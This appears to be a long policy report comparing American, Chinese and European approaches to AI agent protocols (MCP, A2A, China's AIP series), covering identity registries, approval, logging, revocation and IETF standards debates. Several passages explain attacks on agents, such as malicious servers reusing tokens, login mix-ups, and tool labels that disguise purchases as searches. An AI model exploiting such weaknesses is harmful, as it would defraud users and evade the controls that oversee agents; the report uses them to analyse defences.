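The agencies also plan to explore platforms where agents would register. The platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help agents find each other, and list each agent's developer, interfaces and compliance certificates. In important applications, the agencies want verifiable records of what agents do, perhaps using blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. They also want agents to conform to "mainstream societal values", so the same controls could restrict what agents say as well as prevent accidents.

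Some of these aims could become binding. The agencies support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and plan filing requirements, testing and product recalls for sensitive sectors. Everyday office and entertainment agents would face mostly self-assessment and platform rules. Such legal requirements could provide the enforcement that is missing when a voluntary standard marks approval or logging as a MUST. The agencies also want wider use of China's AIP standards at home and a more active Chinese role in writing international standards.

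China took that second aim further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. *China pushes AI agent interoperability and space computing at WAIC 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports a new initiative to standardise how agents work together. At the same conference, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The organization's declared purposes are to promote open-source collaboration, narrow digital divides and make AI safe and accessible. Although it is not a standards body, China could use it to gather support for its agent standards before a vote in one.

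American and Chinese officials agree more about the safety features themselves than their talk of leadership suggests.

| Feature | American guidance and drafts | Chinese Implementation Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has its own identifier, linked to its user or operator | Explore platforms that register agents and manage their identities |
| Limited permissions | Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions | Agents stay within what the user has authorised |
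| Human approval | Useful, but too many requests lead to careless approval | Users keep the final say over autonomous actions |
| Logging | Make actions traceable to a particular agent, and keep evidence of incidents | Verifiable and traceable records in important applications |
| Revocation | Open questions about revoking keys, and quick shutdown of agents in training or testing | Tools to block harmful behaviour, and recalls in sensitive sectors |

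The largest difference is over identity. NIST's approach lets the company or user behind an agent vouch for it, while a registration platform would let its operator influence which agents other agents can find and trust. Under the bargaining model, a feature that shifts control this way is the most likely to cause a dispute.

### The European Union

The European Union relies more on law. Its AI Act sorts systems by risk, and Faveri and colleagues note that high-risk systems face extensive requirements for documentation and monitoring. These include automatic logging and a design that allows effective human oversight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC turn such requirements into detailed standards, and regulators presume that a product meeting an officially recognised one complies with the Act. A company may choose another method, but must then prove compliance without that presumption.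 European standards are therefore the easiest route into a large market and give American and Chinese companies a reason to build in logging and approval even if an agent protocol leaves both optional.

European officials have worried that foreign companies could use their seats in European standards bodies to influence the terms of access to the EU market. In 2022 the EU changed its rules so that national standards organisations take the main decisions on standards that the European Commission requests. Even so, the AI Act may have little effect on everyday agents. Its strictest requirements apply mostly to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would probably not cover an assistant that books flights.

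### Speed against trust

The pessimistic view is that the rewards for being early discourage work on safety features. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the long-term winners of technological revolutions always pioneer the winning standards. If officials believe this, they will see each month spent on a safety feature as a month in which the rival protocol gains users. Neither government can slow its companies down without trusting the other to do the same. The harm from a missing feature comes later and falls mostly on users, who have no part in setting the standards. Geopolitechs describes China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and the American centre's instruction to resist foreign regulation could have a similar effect.

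Companies would hurry even without geopolitical rivalry, which is a problem for this argument. In an August post, NIST attributes weak agent security to the pressure to innovate and to show a return on AI investments. Neither government's policy statements on agents include a clear example of a feature dropped or delayed because the other country was ahead.

Rivalry could also make safety a selling point. FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, urges NIST to prioritise transparency, auditability and attribution (the ability to trace an action to whoever is responsible). It argues that this would help the United States compete with China. A foreign bank or ministry cannot inspect every agent it deals with, so it has good reason to prefer the protocol with better protection.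 At the panel in India, the Google DeepMind speaker recalled that people thought it insane to type a credit card number into a website until HTTPS gave them the confidence to shop online. Rivals also have a reason to look for flaws in each other's products, as NIST's centre does with Chinese models.

But buyers can reward only what they can observe, and they may never find out that another company's agent keeps no logs. They may also see revocation as a threat if it lets a foreign company cut off their agents. Zweifel-Keegan cites a Politico report that the American government had abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models and then reversed the order. According to the report, the episode unnerved executives trying to sell American AI abroad. China meanwhile promises developing countries control over their own digital infrastructure. Competition for these customers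 might therefore put revocation under the customer's control instead of the supplier's.

### How much influence China has

The FDD brief also describes international technical bodies as forums that Chinese entities often dominate. The attendance and leadership figures for 3GPP, the IETF, the main Wi-Fi group and ISO do not support this. In a 2023 Carnegie Endowment article arguing that Washington overstates the threat, Sheehan and Feldgoise report that China took part in 668 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2021, up from 465 in 2005. Only Britain and Germany took part in more. China ran 69 committee secretariats, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth by that measure.

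Sheehan and Feldgoise think that excluding China from standards bodies would do more damage than letting it take part. They argue that a country that wants to impose a bad standard has to get it past a committee of experts and then persuade companies to use it. One company or country can rarely push a bad standard through a large committee that works by consensus, and if it does, the industry can ignore the standard because it is voluntary. They recommend a systematic survey of manipulation and more support for American participants.

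They make an exception for the ITU, where participants complain of weak procedures. Chinese companies reportedly submit dozens of poor proposals there, often because the government pays a subsidy for each one. Some American companies have left. China can also get the ITU to approve a domestic standard and then require it at home as an "international" one, which helps it comply with trade rules. China wanted ISO to approve WAPI for much the same reason.

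The argument is more reassuring about bad standards than about safety features. If companies can ignore a standard that helps a government spy on them, they can also ignore one that requires human approval. Voluntary adoption also offers little protection where a government makes a standard mandatory, as China's agencies intend to do in four sectors. Finally, the argument depends on large committees with varied members, which MCP does not have.

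### Lessons from the early internet

*From TCP/IP to MCP* concludes that security becomes harder to add as a protocol spreads, and that a few people at a few companies control MCP without much accountability. Bucknall and colleagues drew on histories, technical studies and the charters of the organisations involved.

They divide the obstacles to adding security late into practical and economic ones. The practical obstacles include slower software, interruptions to service and the need to keep old products working. The economic obstacle is that a company gains little from adopting a secure version until others do too. Their four examples are HTTPS, IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI. IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, dates from 1998 but still serves only about half of users because it doesn't work directly with the old system. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, adds signatures to the directory that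 turns website names into addresses, and its adoption is still below 10 per cent. RPKI, which protects the routes that internet traffic takes, has only recently reached 50 per cent adoption.

MCP has begun to show the same pattern. Its first authorisation scheme let apps register themselves with servers automatically. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found a flaw in this step in 96.6 per cent of the servers tested. MCP's maintainers moved to a different scheme in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software would run any command in an app's settings without checking it. One proposed repair, starting only verified servers, would have broken every existing server that apps launch through these commands. Anthropic replied that app developers were responsible for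 protecting the settings.

The second conclusion is about who can change such decisions. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say over MCP. The charter of the Agentic AI Foundation allows at most eight top-tier members, each of which appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Gold members, the next tier, share one board seat and have none on the technical committee. During the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including any increase in the limit on top-tier members. At the IETF, by contrast, 20 eligible participants can start a process to remove a leader.

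Under these rules, Huawei, which recently joined as a gold member, can get a top-tier seat only if one of the eight American companies leaves or the seat limit rises. Chinese officials would therefore have a reason to support their own protocol even if MCP were perfectly secure.

The historical comparison has weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that MCP already has a security deficit, only that the conditions for one exist. Their four main examples all involve slow adoption, but TLS 1.3, the current version of web encryption, spread much faster after its 2018 release, largely because a few companies run so many of the browsers and servers. The same could happen with MCP, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might help its security.

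### A shared minimum

Some analysts think the two governments could agree on a few safety features even if they never agree on a protocol. Geopolitechs warns that completely incompatible systems could fragment the global AI environment, and argues that countries will probably still need a basic consensus on safety protocols, logging, permissions and risk controls. Agents cross borders, so each country benefits from being able to trace the other's agents when something goes wrong. The overlap in the table above also suggests that neither government would have to give up much to agree on a minimum set of safety features.

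Ben Bucknall also led an earlier paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), on what such an agreement could safely include. It starts from the fact that rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

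The paper assesses four areas of AI safety, which are protocols, shared infrastructure, methods of verifying claims about AI systems, and methods of evaluating AI. For each area, it considers whether cooperation could speed up dangerous AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. It rates verification and protocols as the easier areas for cooperation, protocols because writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know.

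However, they use "protocols" to mean agreed safety practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident, not the messages that agents exchange. Their reasoning applies better to some parts of an agent protocol than to others. A common log format or a rule for limiting tokens would use well-known techniques and reveal few secrets. A shared registry would be more like the infrastructure they consider riskier, because one partner could tamper with it.

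These ratings are the authors' own judgements, which they did not test against past agreements. They also set out to compare risks and not benefits, so cooperation in an area rated safe could achieve little. They acknowledge that countries use standards for their own advantage and that politics can lower the quality of the resulting standards. Researchers may find it easier to cooperate than officials do. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017.

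A shared minimum would also be hard to check. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a precedent for a joint commitment to human approval, but it included no public means of verification. A promise that agents will keep logs could have the same problem. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest joint research on verifiable audits, whose results outsiders could confirm. A rival might hide a flaw in the auditing method, so they propose developing it in public and paying people who find mistakes. Public review exposed the flaws in China's ZUC cipher before any phone used it.

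## What the agent protocol texts require

The agent protocol specifications, which developers build from, are less strict than the policy statements around them. Neither MCP nor A2A requires an agent to get a person's approval before it acts, and the official description of AIP mentions no approval step. AIP is much stricter about identity, relying on registration providers that identify each agent and can suspend or revoke its identity.

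The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026, and A2A was at version 1.0 in August. China released AIP on 26 June as a guidance series, GB/Z 185-2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's official explanation of the series, *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), paraphrases the rules. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a draft of a related design submitted to the IETF in January, contains exact requirement wording. The draft has almost the same structure as the Chinese series, uses the name AIP for its interaction rules and links to a code repository called AIP-PUB. The two are probably closely related, but their wording may differ, and the IETF has not endorsed the draft.

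| Feature | MCP, July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 | AIP series (June 2026) and related draft (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Apps SHOULD give a name, which nobody verifies | Servers MUST authenticate requests; agent cards MAY carry a signature | Series: agents "shall" authenticate each other first. Draft: agents MUST be able to present an identity |
| Authorisation | OPTIONAL; servers that use it MUST reject tokens meant for others | Cards can list the permissions each skill needs | Series: access depends on credentials. Draft: tool access SHOULD support minimal permissions |
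| Human approval | A person SHOULD be able to refuse tool calls | A task can wait for authorisation, with no duty to ask a person | No approval step in the official account or the draft |
| Logging | Apps SHOULD log tool use | Recommended in separate guidance for companies | Series: codes make agents traceable. Draft: identity operations SHOULD be auditable |
| Revocation | Servers MUST refuse invalid or expired tokens; no rule on early withdrawal | A cancel request, which may fail; the login system handles tokens | Series: identities can be suspended or revoked. Draft: credential services SHOULD support both |

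Although the Chinese series uses "shall", it is guidance and binds only those who choose to follow it.

### Behind the requirement words

An MCP app SHOULD send its name and version with every request. However, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the protocol does not verify these details, and servers SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions. The login system can identify an app more reliably. The app can use a web address as its ID, and the login server downloads a description of the app from that address. This identifies the app but not the individual agent, so two people using the same assistant app would share an ID.

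A2A's signed cards are more informative, when makers use them. A guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website explains how the cards are signed and checked. The signer puts the card's fields in a standard order and removes stray spaces, so that both sides work from identical text, then signs that text with a secret key. The recipient downloads the matching public key and tests the signature, which fails if anyone has changed even one character. The recipient must also confirm that the key belongs to the company named on the card, because a forger could sign with its own key.

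A2A servers MUST authenticate every request, but according to *A2A Protocol*, an online guide that quotes the specification, each server applies the authentication requirements that its own card declares. A server that declares none would seem to have nothing to check. The guide also notes that live services MUST use encrypted connections, while clients only SHOULD check the server's certificate. A client that skips this check could open an encrypted connection to an impostor.

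MCP's rules on permissions are detailed, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the whole login framework OPTIONAL, and programs that run on the user's own computer SHOULD NOT use it. Servers that use the framework can attach scopes to a token to label what its holder may do. An app SHOULD request only the scopes it needs, so a token for reading a calendar need not allow changes to it. If a later call needs another scope, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope, and the app SHOULD then request a token that includes it. A2A cards can list the scopes for each skill. As AGNTCY points out, A2A also bars add-ons from providing a way around an agent's main security controls.

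A server can also mark details of an MCP call, such as the fare class, for the app to copy into the headers of the web request. A gateway can then filter calls by these details as well as by the tool's name. Every intermediary can read those headers, so Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises server developers not to mark passwords or personal data.

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) contains MCP's firmest sentence on human approval: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" has no formal force because it is in lower case, and the same page gives requirement words their formal meaning only in capitals. The formal rule, in *Tools*, is that there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call. The November version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) has the same SHOULD, so the wording did not change in July 2026.

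To avoid tiring users with prompts, many developers will want their apps to ask for approval only before risky tool calls. Tools can carry labels that describe their behaviour, but a malicious tool's label could describe a purchase as a harmless search. MCP therefore requires apps to distrust these labels unless they come from a trusted server. That leaves each developer to decide which calls are risky.

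In Liu and colleagues' design, users start tasks and supply "authorization and policy input", but the design never requires an agent to stop and ask. Chinese agencies had wanted users to keep the final say over agents' autonomous actions, and the ministry's account of the series does not include that aim either. There is a similar gap between American guidance and American protocols, as NIST favours a separate identifier for every agent but MCP does not provide one.

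MCP still advises that apps SHOULD log tool use for audits, but it is phasing out a separate feature called Logging. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) marks the feature as deprecated, meaning that new products SHOULD NOT adopt it, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives July 2027 as the earliest date for its removal. The feature only sends diagnostic messages from a server to an app, such as a notice that a database connection has failed. It was never an audit trail, and its messages could not contain personal information. The July version of MCP also documents a standard way to attach a trace identifier to each call, which helps investigators match the records of different companies.

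The same version deprecates Roots, a feature that lets an app tell a server which folders to work in. Developers can instead list the folders in the server's own settings, which may be a firmer limit, or pass them as inputs to each call. If a language model fills in those inputs, the limit depends on the model getting them right.

### Five versions of one clause

MCP's login clause shows that safety wording can become stronger and still be easy to avoid. In November 2024, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) described authentication and authorisation as "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and let each pair of developers arrange their own.

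The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol introduced an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft version of the system that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anyone who adopted the framework had to follow strict rules, such as serving login pages over encrypted connections, but adoption was optional.

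In June 2025 the maintainers added a rule to stop malicious servers from using the tokens they receive to access other servers. Suppose the traveller's assistant uses a calendar server and a malicious weather server. If the assistant sends the weather server a token that the calendar server also accepts, the weather server's owner can use it to read the calendar. The change list in Model Context Protocol (2025) requires apps to name the intended server whenever they request a token. A calendar server that checks the name will refuse a token meant for the weather server. The July 2026 text makes this check mandatory (a "MUST").

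In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol added support for granting permissions step by step, called incremental consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025). For example, an assistant could start with permission to search for fares and ask for permission to buy only once it had found a ticket.

The July 2026 version also guards against an attack on logins. Suppose an assistant can log in through an honest airline and through a fraudulent travel site. An attacker may trick the assistant into treating a login with the airline as a login with the travel site. The assistant then passes the airline's one-time code to the travel site, which can exchange it for a token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), login servers SHOULD attach their name to the code, and apps MUST check any name they receive. The assistant would see the airline's name instead of the travel site's and stop.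 The maintainers expect to change the SHOULD to a MUST in a later version.

The March 2025 text recommended support for self-registration (SHOULD), but the July 2026 text makes it optional (MAY), and new products should avoid it. This step was flawed on most of the servers tested.

The authorization framework stayed OPTIONAL in the June version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the November version (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025) and the current text. The changes since 2024 have therefore given a good deal of protection to users of servers with a login system, but none to users of servers without one.

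The maintainers' reasons were practical. The Model Context Protocol release post says developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation and describes the July name check as closing a security hole. It does not mention China or any other government. China's series came out a month before the July version, but the rule against misused tokens was already a year old. Ordinary security work is enough to explain the stronger clause.

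### The Chinese series

The China Electronics Standardization Institute organised more than 70 companies to draft the GB/Z 185-2026 series, under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its seven parts cover the general architecture (Part 1), identity codes (Part 2), identity management (Part 3), how an agent describes its abilities (Part 4), how other agents find it (Part 5), how agents interact (Part 6) and how they use tools (Part 7).

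The architecture divides responsibilities among five domains. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a flight. The traveller belongs to the user domain, and the assistant and the travel agency's agent belong to the agent domain. The management service domain registers both agents and issues their credentials. The interconnection service domain keeps the directory in which the assistant finds the agency, and it can also route their messages. The fare database is in the resource access domain. The domains are areas of responsibility, not separate machines, and the related draft allows one organisation to run several. A single company could therefore register agents, decide which ones appear in the directory and carry their messages.

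Before the agency's agent can take bookings, its provider submits it to a registration service for verification. If the agent passes, the service opens an account, allocates an identity code and issues credentials, which the agent uses to prove that the identity code is its own. The agency then publishes a description of the agent's abilities. When the assistant finds it, both agents first check each other's identity, then use the results to decide what access to allow. The registration service can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the account.

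Each agent has a unique code. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the code may contain the registration centre, the agent's provider, serial numbers for the agent and for the running copy, and a check code. The check code can catch copying errors, but anyone can copy a correct code, so the credentials have to prove identity. The service that verifies them SHOULD check that they are genuine, in date and neither suspended nor revoked.

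*China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports on a June press conference by SAC, the Chinese standards agency. SAC plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot organisations have tested them and given enough feedback. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may then need a code that meets Chinese standards. SAC also plans standards for auditing agents and for trading by agents, but it is unclear whether these will be mandatory.

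The plan could still change, as China's WAPI mandate for Wi-Fi did after foreign companies and governments objected. But publishing guidance first makes a later mandate easier, because companies can build and test products before the law requires them and officials can point to working systems. SESEC considers it highly likely that China will then propose its agent protocols to ISO, the IEC and the ITU.

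### The two uses of an identity code

Chinese officials want agents that people can trust, manage and trace, as well as connect, according to *智能体互联首套国家级标准体系发布，AI进入“协同时代”* (Zhu, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the standards institute, told Yicai that the series sets limits for safe interaction in advance, as agents grow more autonomous and begin to act in the physical world. The ministry adds that MCP and A2A do not fully meet industry's needs. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) also cites the state broadcaster's claim that standard components will cut development costs.

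There is a good safety case for registered identities. Suppose an agent takes payment for tickets that do not exist. If the agent is identified only by a web address, victims can block it, but the fraudster can return with a new address the same afternoon. If the agent has a registered identity, investigators can trace it to the company behind the agent. The registration service suspends the agent's credentials, every agent that checks them refuses to deal with the fraudster, and the directory can remove the listing. The fraudster then has to pass verification again to return.

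The same steps would stop an agent that distributes banned books or helps workers organise a strike. Other agents that check its credentials would see that they are suspended, but not necessarily why. The ministry's account lists the power to suspend and revoke credentials but does not set out grounds for using it or a way to appeal. If the codes become mandatory, losing one could shut an agent out of the Chinese market. Police forces that use TETRA radios accept a similar power to disable them remotely because they own the radios, but an agent's owner would be subject to somebody else's decision.

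*Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires every agent to register with a gateway to get an identity code. An agent tells the gateway what it wants done, and the gateway returns a ranked list of candidates. The gateway's operator could quietly disadvantage a lawful agent it disliked by ranking it last, without having to revoke anything. In the draft's main procedure, the agent then talks directly to its chosen candidate over an encrypted channel, but in the customer-service example the gateway passes the result back. The gateway would always learn what the agent had asked for, but it is unclear how much of the task it would see. The draft comes from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, and the IETF has not adopted it.

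Identity codes also create a privacy problem. A personal assistant usually works for one person, so a permanent code for the assistant becomes a code for its owner. A hotel, a clinic and a bookshop that compared their records could see that the same person had used all three, even if none of them knew a name. The verification service might learn even more, because if the clinic checks the assistant's status with the service before each appointment, the service gets a list of who visits the clinic and when.

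Under the Chinese series, agents would check identities before every interaction. These identities are comparable to number plates, which let police trace dangerous drivers and also track law-abiding ones. But the checks would be more frequent than plate checks, since shops do not record a customer's plate at every purchase.

Designers could reduce these risks and keep much of the safety benefit. An assistant could use a different code with each service, which the rule of one agent per code seems to permit. The hotel and the clinic could then not link the codes, though the registry still could in a fraud investigation. Clinics could also download the full list of revoked credentials once a day, so that the verification service would not learn which credentials they checked. However, it could then take up to a day for everyone to stop dealing with a revoked agent.

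Neither change would limit the government's power over the registry. The ministry refers to registration providers in the plural, so agents might have a choice of provider, but every provider would presumably follow the same government's orders.

### Identity without a central registry

The Agent Network Protocol handles identity differently, using decentralised identifiers that an owner can create without applying to a central registry. *AI Agent Protocol CG Project Progress* describes a version called did:wba that relies on existing websites. The document comes from a community group at W3C, the main standards body for the web.

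Under such a scheme, an agency that sells flights puts its agent's public key in a small file on its website. The agent signs its messages with the matching secret key. The traveller's assistant downloads the file and checks the signature to confirm that the agent belongs to whoever controls that site. No official has to approve the agent first, and no registry receives a query each time two agents connect.

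That independence makes a dishonest agent harder to stop. Its owner can withdraw the key, but a fraudster has no reason to. A court could order the web host or domain registrar to act, but that might take down the whole website to stop one agent. Otherwise each potential victim has to block the agent separately. A new domain costs little, and police may not be able to find its owner.

Decentralised identity therefore protects lawful agents from a hostile registry but gives less protection from anonymous fraud. It also leaves some central control in place, because websites depend on hosts and domain registrars. The community group still plans to finish the rules for authentication and authorisation, so its protocol is not yet a full alternative to AIP. A country could combine the two approaches by requiring registration only for agents that handle payments or medical records and letting the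 rest identify themselves through a website.

### From an AIP agent to an MCP tool

Companies will probably build gateways between the Chinese and American protocols whatever their governments decide, because customers will want services that use the other side's protocol. Suppose the traveller in Shanghai has an assistant with an AIP identity code and authorises it to buy one ticket for up to $400. An American airline sells tickets through an MCP server that requires a login. A gateway company accepts the assistant's request under AIP and makes the purchase under MCP. The design by Liu and colleagues allows for a tool gateway but does not define a translation to MCP, so the gateway's behaviour in this example is inferred from each protocol's rules.

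The assistant first proves its identity to the gateway. The gateway then logs in to the airline's system as an app and gets its own token, because MCP does not let it pass on the assistant's credentials as an access token. Under MCP's rules, an app MUST NOT send a server any token that the server's own login system did not issue, and servers MUST NOT accept or pass on any other tokens. The gateway could add the assistant's identity code to its messages as a label, but the airline would have no standard way to verify it.

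The gateway can request a scope for buying tickets, but MCP does not define a scope limited to one ticket under $400. Unless the airline has created such a scope, its server will accept a second purchase or a $4,000 fare. Only the gateway can then enforce the traveller's limit, by counting purchases and checking prices before it sends each call. If the airline refuses a call because of a missing scope, MCP advises an app acting for a user to request a token with wider permissions. The gateway should be careful about following this advice, because the new token could let it do more than the traveller authorised.

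Before charging the card, the airline's tool can return a question, such as whether a price of $385 is acceptable. The gateway has to translate the question into an AIP message, wait for the traveller's answer and repeat the call with that answer attached. If the purchase depends on such a question and the gateway has not declared that it can handle them, the server MUST return an error, which is safe because no purchase takes place. But an answer of "accept" does not prove that a person gave it. The traveller may have tapped a button, or the gateway may be set to accept every price under $400.

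The gateway also has to keep each customer's approvals separate. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* describe an attack on MCP servers that log in to another service on behalf of many apps. The login page may have saved the user's approval of one app and therefore not ask for approval of an attacker's app. Such servers MUST therefore record which apps each user has approved. This gateway receives AIP requests, so the rule may not strictly apply to it, but it would need the same kind of record.

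Revocation is the feature most likely to fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the registration service suspends the assistant at noon, but the gateway's token with the airline is valid until one o'clock. The airline does not check the Chinese registry, so it keeps accepting the token. The gateway will stop the next purchase if it checks the assistant's status before every call. If it checked only when the assistant connected that morning, the assistant can keep buying for another hour, or longer if the gateway renews the token. The airline can cut off the gateway, but if all the gateway's customers share one token, this blocks all of them.

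| Feature | On the AIP side | What reaches the airline | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code backed by a registration provider | The gateway's own login, perhaps with the code as an unverified label | Adding the label; MCP's token ban is in the text |
| Approval record | The traveller's consent to one ticket | An "accept", without proof of who gave it | The translation; the question and answer are in MCP |
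| Permission limit | One ticket for up to $400 | A general permission to buy tickets | The scope, and the gateway's checks on price and number |
| Revocation | A suspended identity | Nothing, unless the gateway stops its calls | The gateway's status checks; suspension is in the AIP series |

None of the four features passes through the gateway intact by default. A custom extension could carry more of them, because MCP allows optional additions to its login rules. The gateway might send a signed statement containing the assistant's code, the price limit and the time of the traveller's consent. The airline could keep this as evidence, but it would have to trust the gateway's signature and would still need a way to learn about suspensions from a Chinese registry.

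Logs are easier to link across the two protocols. If the gateway uses one trace identifier for both halves of the purchase, investigators can match its AIP records with the airline's MCP records. They would still need the gateway company's cooperation to learn which assistant placed the order, and that company may be in a country whose courts they cannot use.

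## Records of standards meetings and consortia on agents

Chinese and American companies already work in the IETF, so it is an obvious place to write common rules for carrying protections between the two countries' protocols. In 2026, IETF engineers debated whether to start writing them.

They did so in "birds of a feather" sessions, or BoFs, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as initial discussions of a topic. If a session goes well, the IETF's leadership may approve a working group with a charter, which sets out what the group will and will not write. Much of the argument about safety features was therefore about the wording of charters.

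### Shenzhen, March 2026

The first session, CATALIST, took place in Shenzhen on 18 March. Speakers presented six plans for agents, on topics such as how agents find each other and what networks should do for them. The IETF's notes, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* (2026), record that one participant, Muhammad Usama Sardar, objected at the start that security should have stayed on the agenda. The chairs encouraged people to raise security in their talks and on the mailing list.

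The notes don't record who removed the topic or why. Six ten-minute talks took up half of the two hours, so lack of time is a plausible reason. Engineers held a separate meeting on agent security the next day. About 40 people attended in person and 60 online, according to *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*, and the talks covered gaps in current standards and how agents from different organisations should log in to each other.

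The separation still had a drawback. Peter Liu told the main session that the IETF had a security community and a non-security community, and that the security community needed agreed use cases before it could contribute requirements and work out the threats. To list the ways to attack a flight booking, for example, people must first decide which agents take part in it and what each may do.

At the end, the chairs asked whether the IETF should have a continuing activity to coordinate work on agents. Participants voted 100 to 43 in favour, with 11 expressing no opinion. The vote did not commit anyone to a protocol. David Schinazi had warned that the IETF is good at solving particular problems and less effective at paradigm shifts.

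### Vienna, July 2026

On 23 July a session in Vienna considered a working group called agentproto. Its backers wanted a new layer between protocols such as MCP and A2A and the transport protocols that move the data. The layer would keep track of long interactions with several participants, some of whom might exchange speech or large files.

The backers gave the example of a business traveller who says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" while several agents are at work. The cancellation has to overtake any bulk data already in transit, pass through the intermediate agents to the one booking the hotel, and leave the flight unchanged. They argued that ordinary web requests cannot do this because each request is independent, and that a common alternative, WebSocket, cannot give one message priority or shut down only part of a connection. Such a cancellation would be safer than A2A's cancel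 request, which reaches one agent and may fail.

The chairs then took eight shows of hands, which IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe as non-binding.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
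| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Many people evidently wanted the group but disliked its scope. If the same 210 or so people took part in both polls, at least 68 voted for a working group with this charter and also said the charter's scope was wrong. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, a backer, said afterwards that "correct" should not be confused with "complete". Some of the 124 may have wanted a longer charter, and judging by the debate, others wanted a much shorter one.

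In the last two rows, more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to build anything, which is a warning about adoption. Only 110 people answered the last question, which the chairs added during the session, so the comparison is rough. The gap still matters because a well-designed cancellation message protects travellers only if the makers of assistants and booking agents implement it.

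Protocol makers had reasons to hesitate. Maxwell Gerber pointed out in the chat that MCP's maintainers were about to remove sessions from the protocol so that a server need not remember earlier requests. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer when they already handled sessions and context at scale. But one of the people behind MCP had proposed a change to the draft charter, which was some sign of cooperation.

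The session ended without a charter but with plans for a new mailing list, where the chairs would revise the scope and check whether the room's support was real. A week later, *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) incorrectly reported that the IETF had chartered the group "with strong consensus". The group's status after the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco is unclear. The agenda for another session there lists agentproto as related work, which does not mean that it had a charter.

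Even with quick approval, a group that received its first draft in November 2026 and took 774 days, the average Simcoe found for earlier IETF standards, would not publish until around the start of 2029.

### Safety features passed between groups

The draft charter put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected to the blanket exclusion and wanted the protocol to carry audit signals so that apps could detect misuse such as fake calls. With those signals, an assistant could warn its user that a voice on a call came from an unknown agent. Bisht did not expect a protocol to solve deepfakes.

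Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, another backer, responded to the general point by saying that other engineers were expected to work out what an agent is, what it may do and how to communicate the policy. He said that work belonged in OAuth, the IETF's group for the login system that MCP uses. This division of labour is sensible if the OAuth group does the work. But Kathleen Moriarty had already remarked in the chat that OAuth did not fit agents well and that people were proposing alternatives.

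Stephen Farrell went further, saying that nobody had demonstrated a safe way to handle something as complicated as the authorisation information that builds up when a request passes from agent to agent. Each agent may have to show why it is entitled to act, so the payment service at the end of the chain might receive a record of the traveller's permission to the assistant, the assistant's instruction to the agency and the agency's request to a fare supplier. Farrell suggested waiting for others to produce a working example, after which the IETF could fill the gaps.

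Justin Richer pointed out that an agent often gains rights within a narrower task, though people tend to assume that permissions shrink at each step. For example, a travel agency's agent can issue tickets, which the traveller cannot, but it should be able to do so only for that traveller's booking. Richer added that no part of the system should have to know everything or hold every right.

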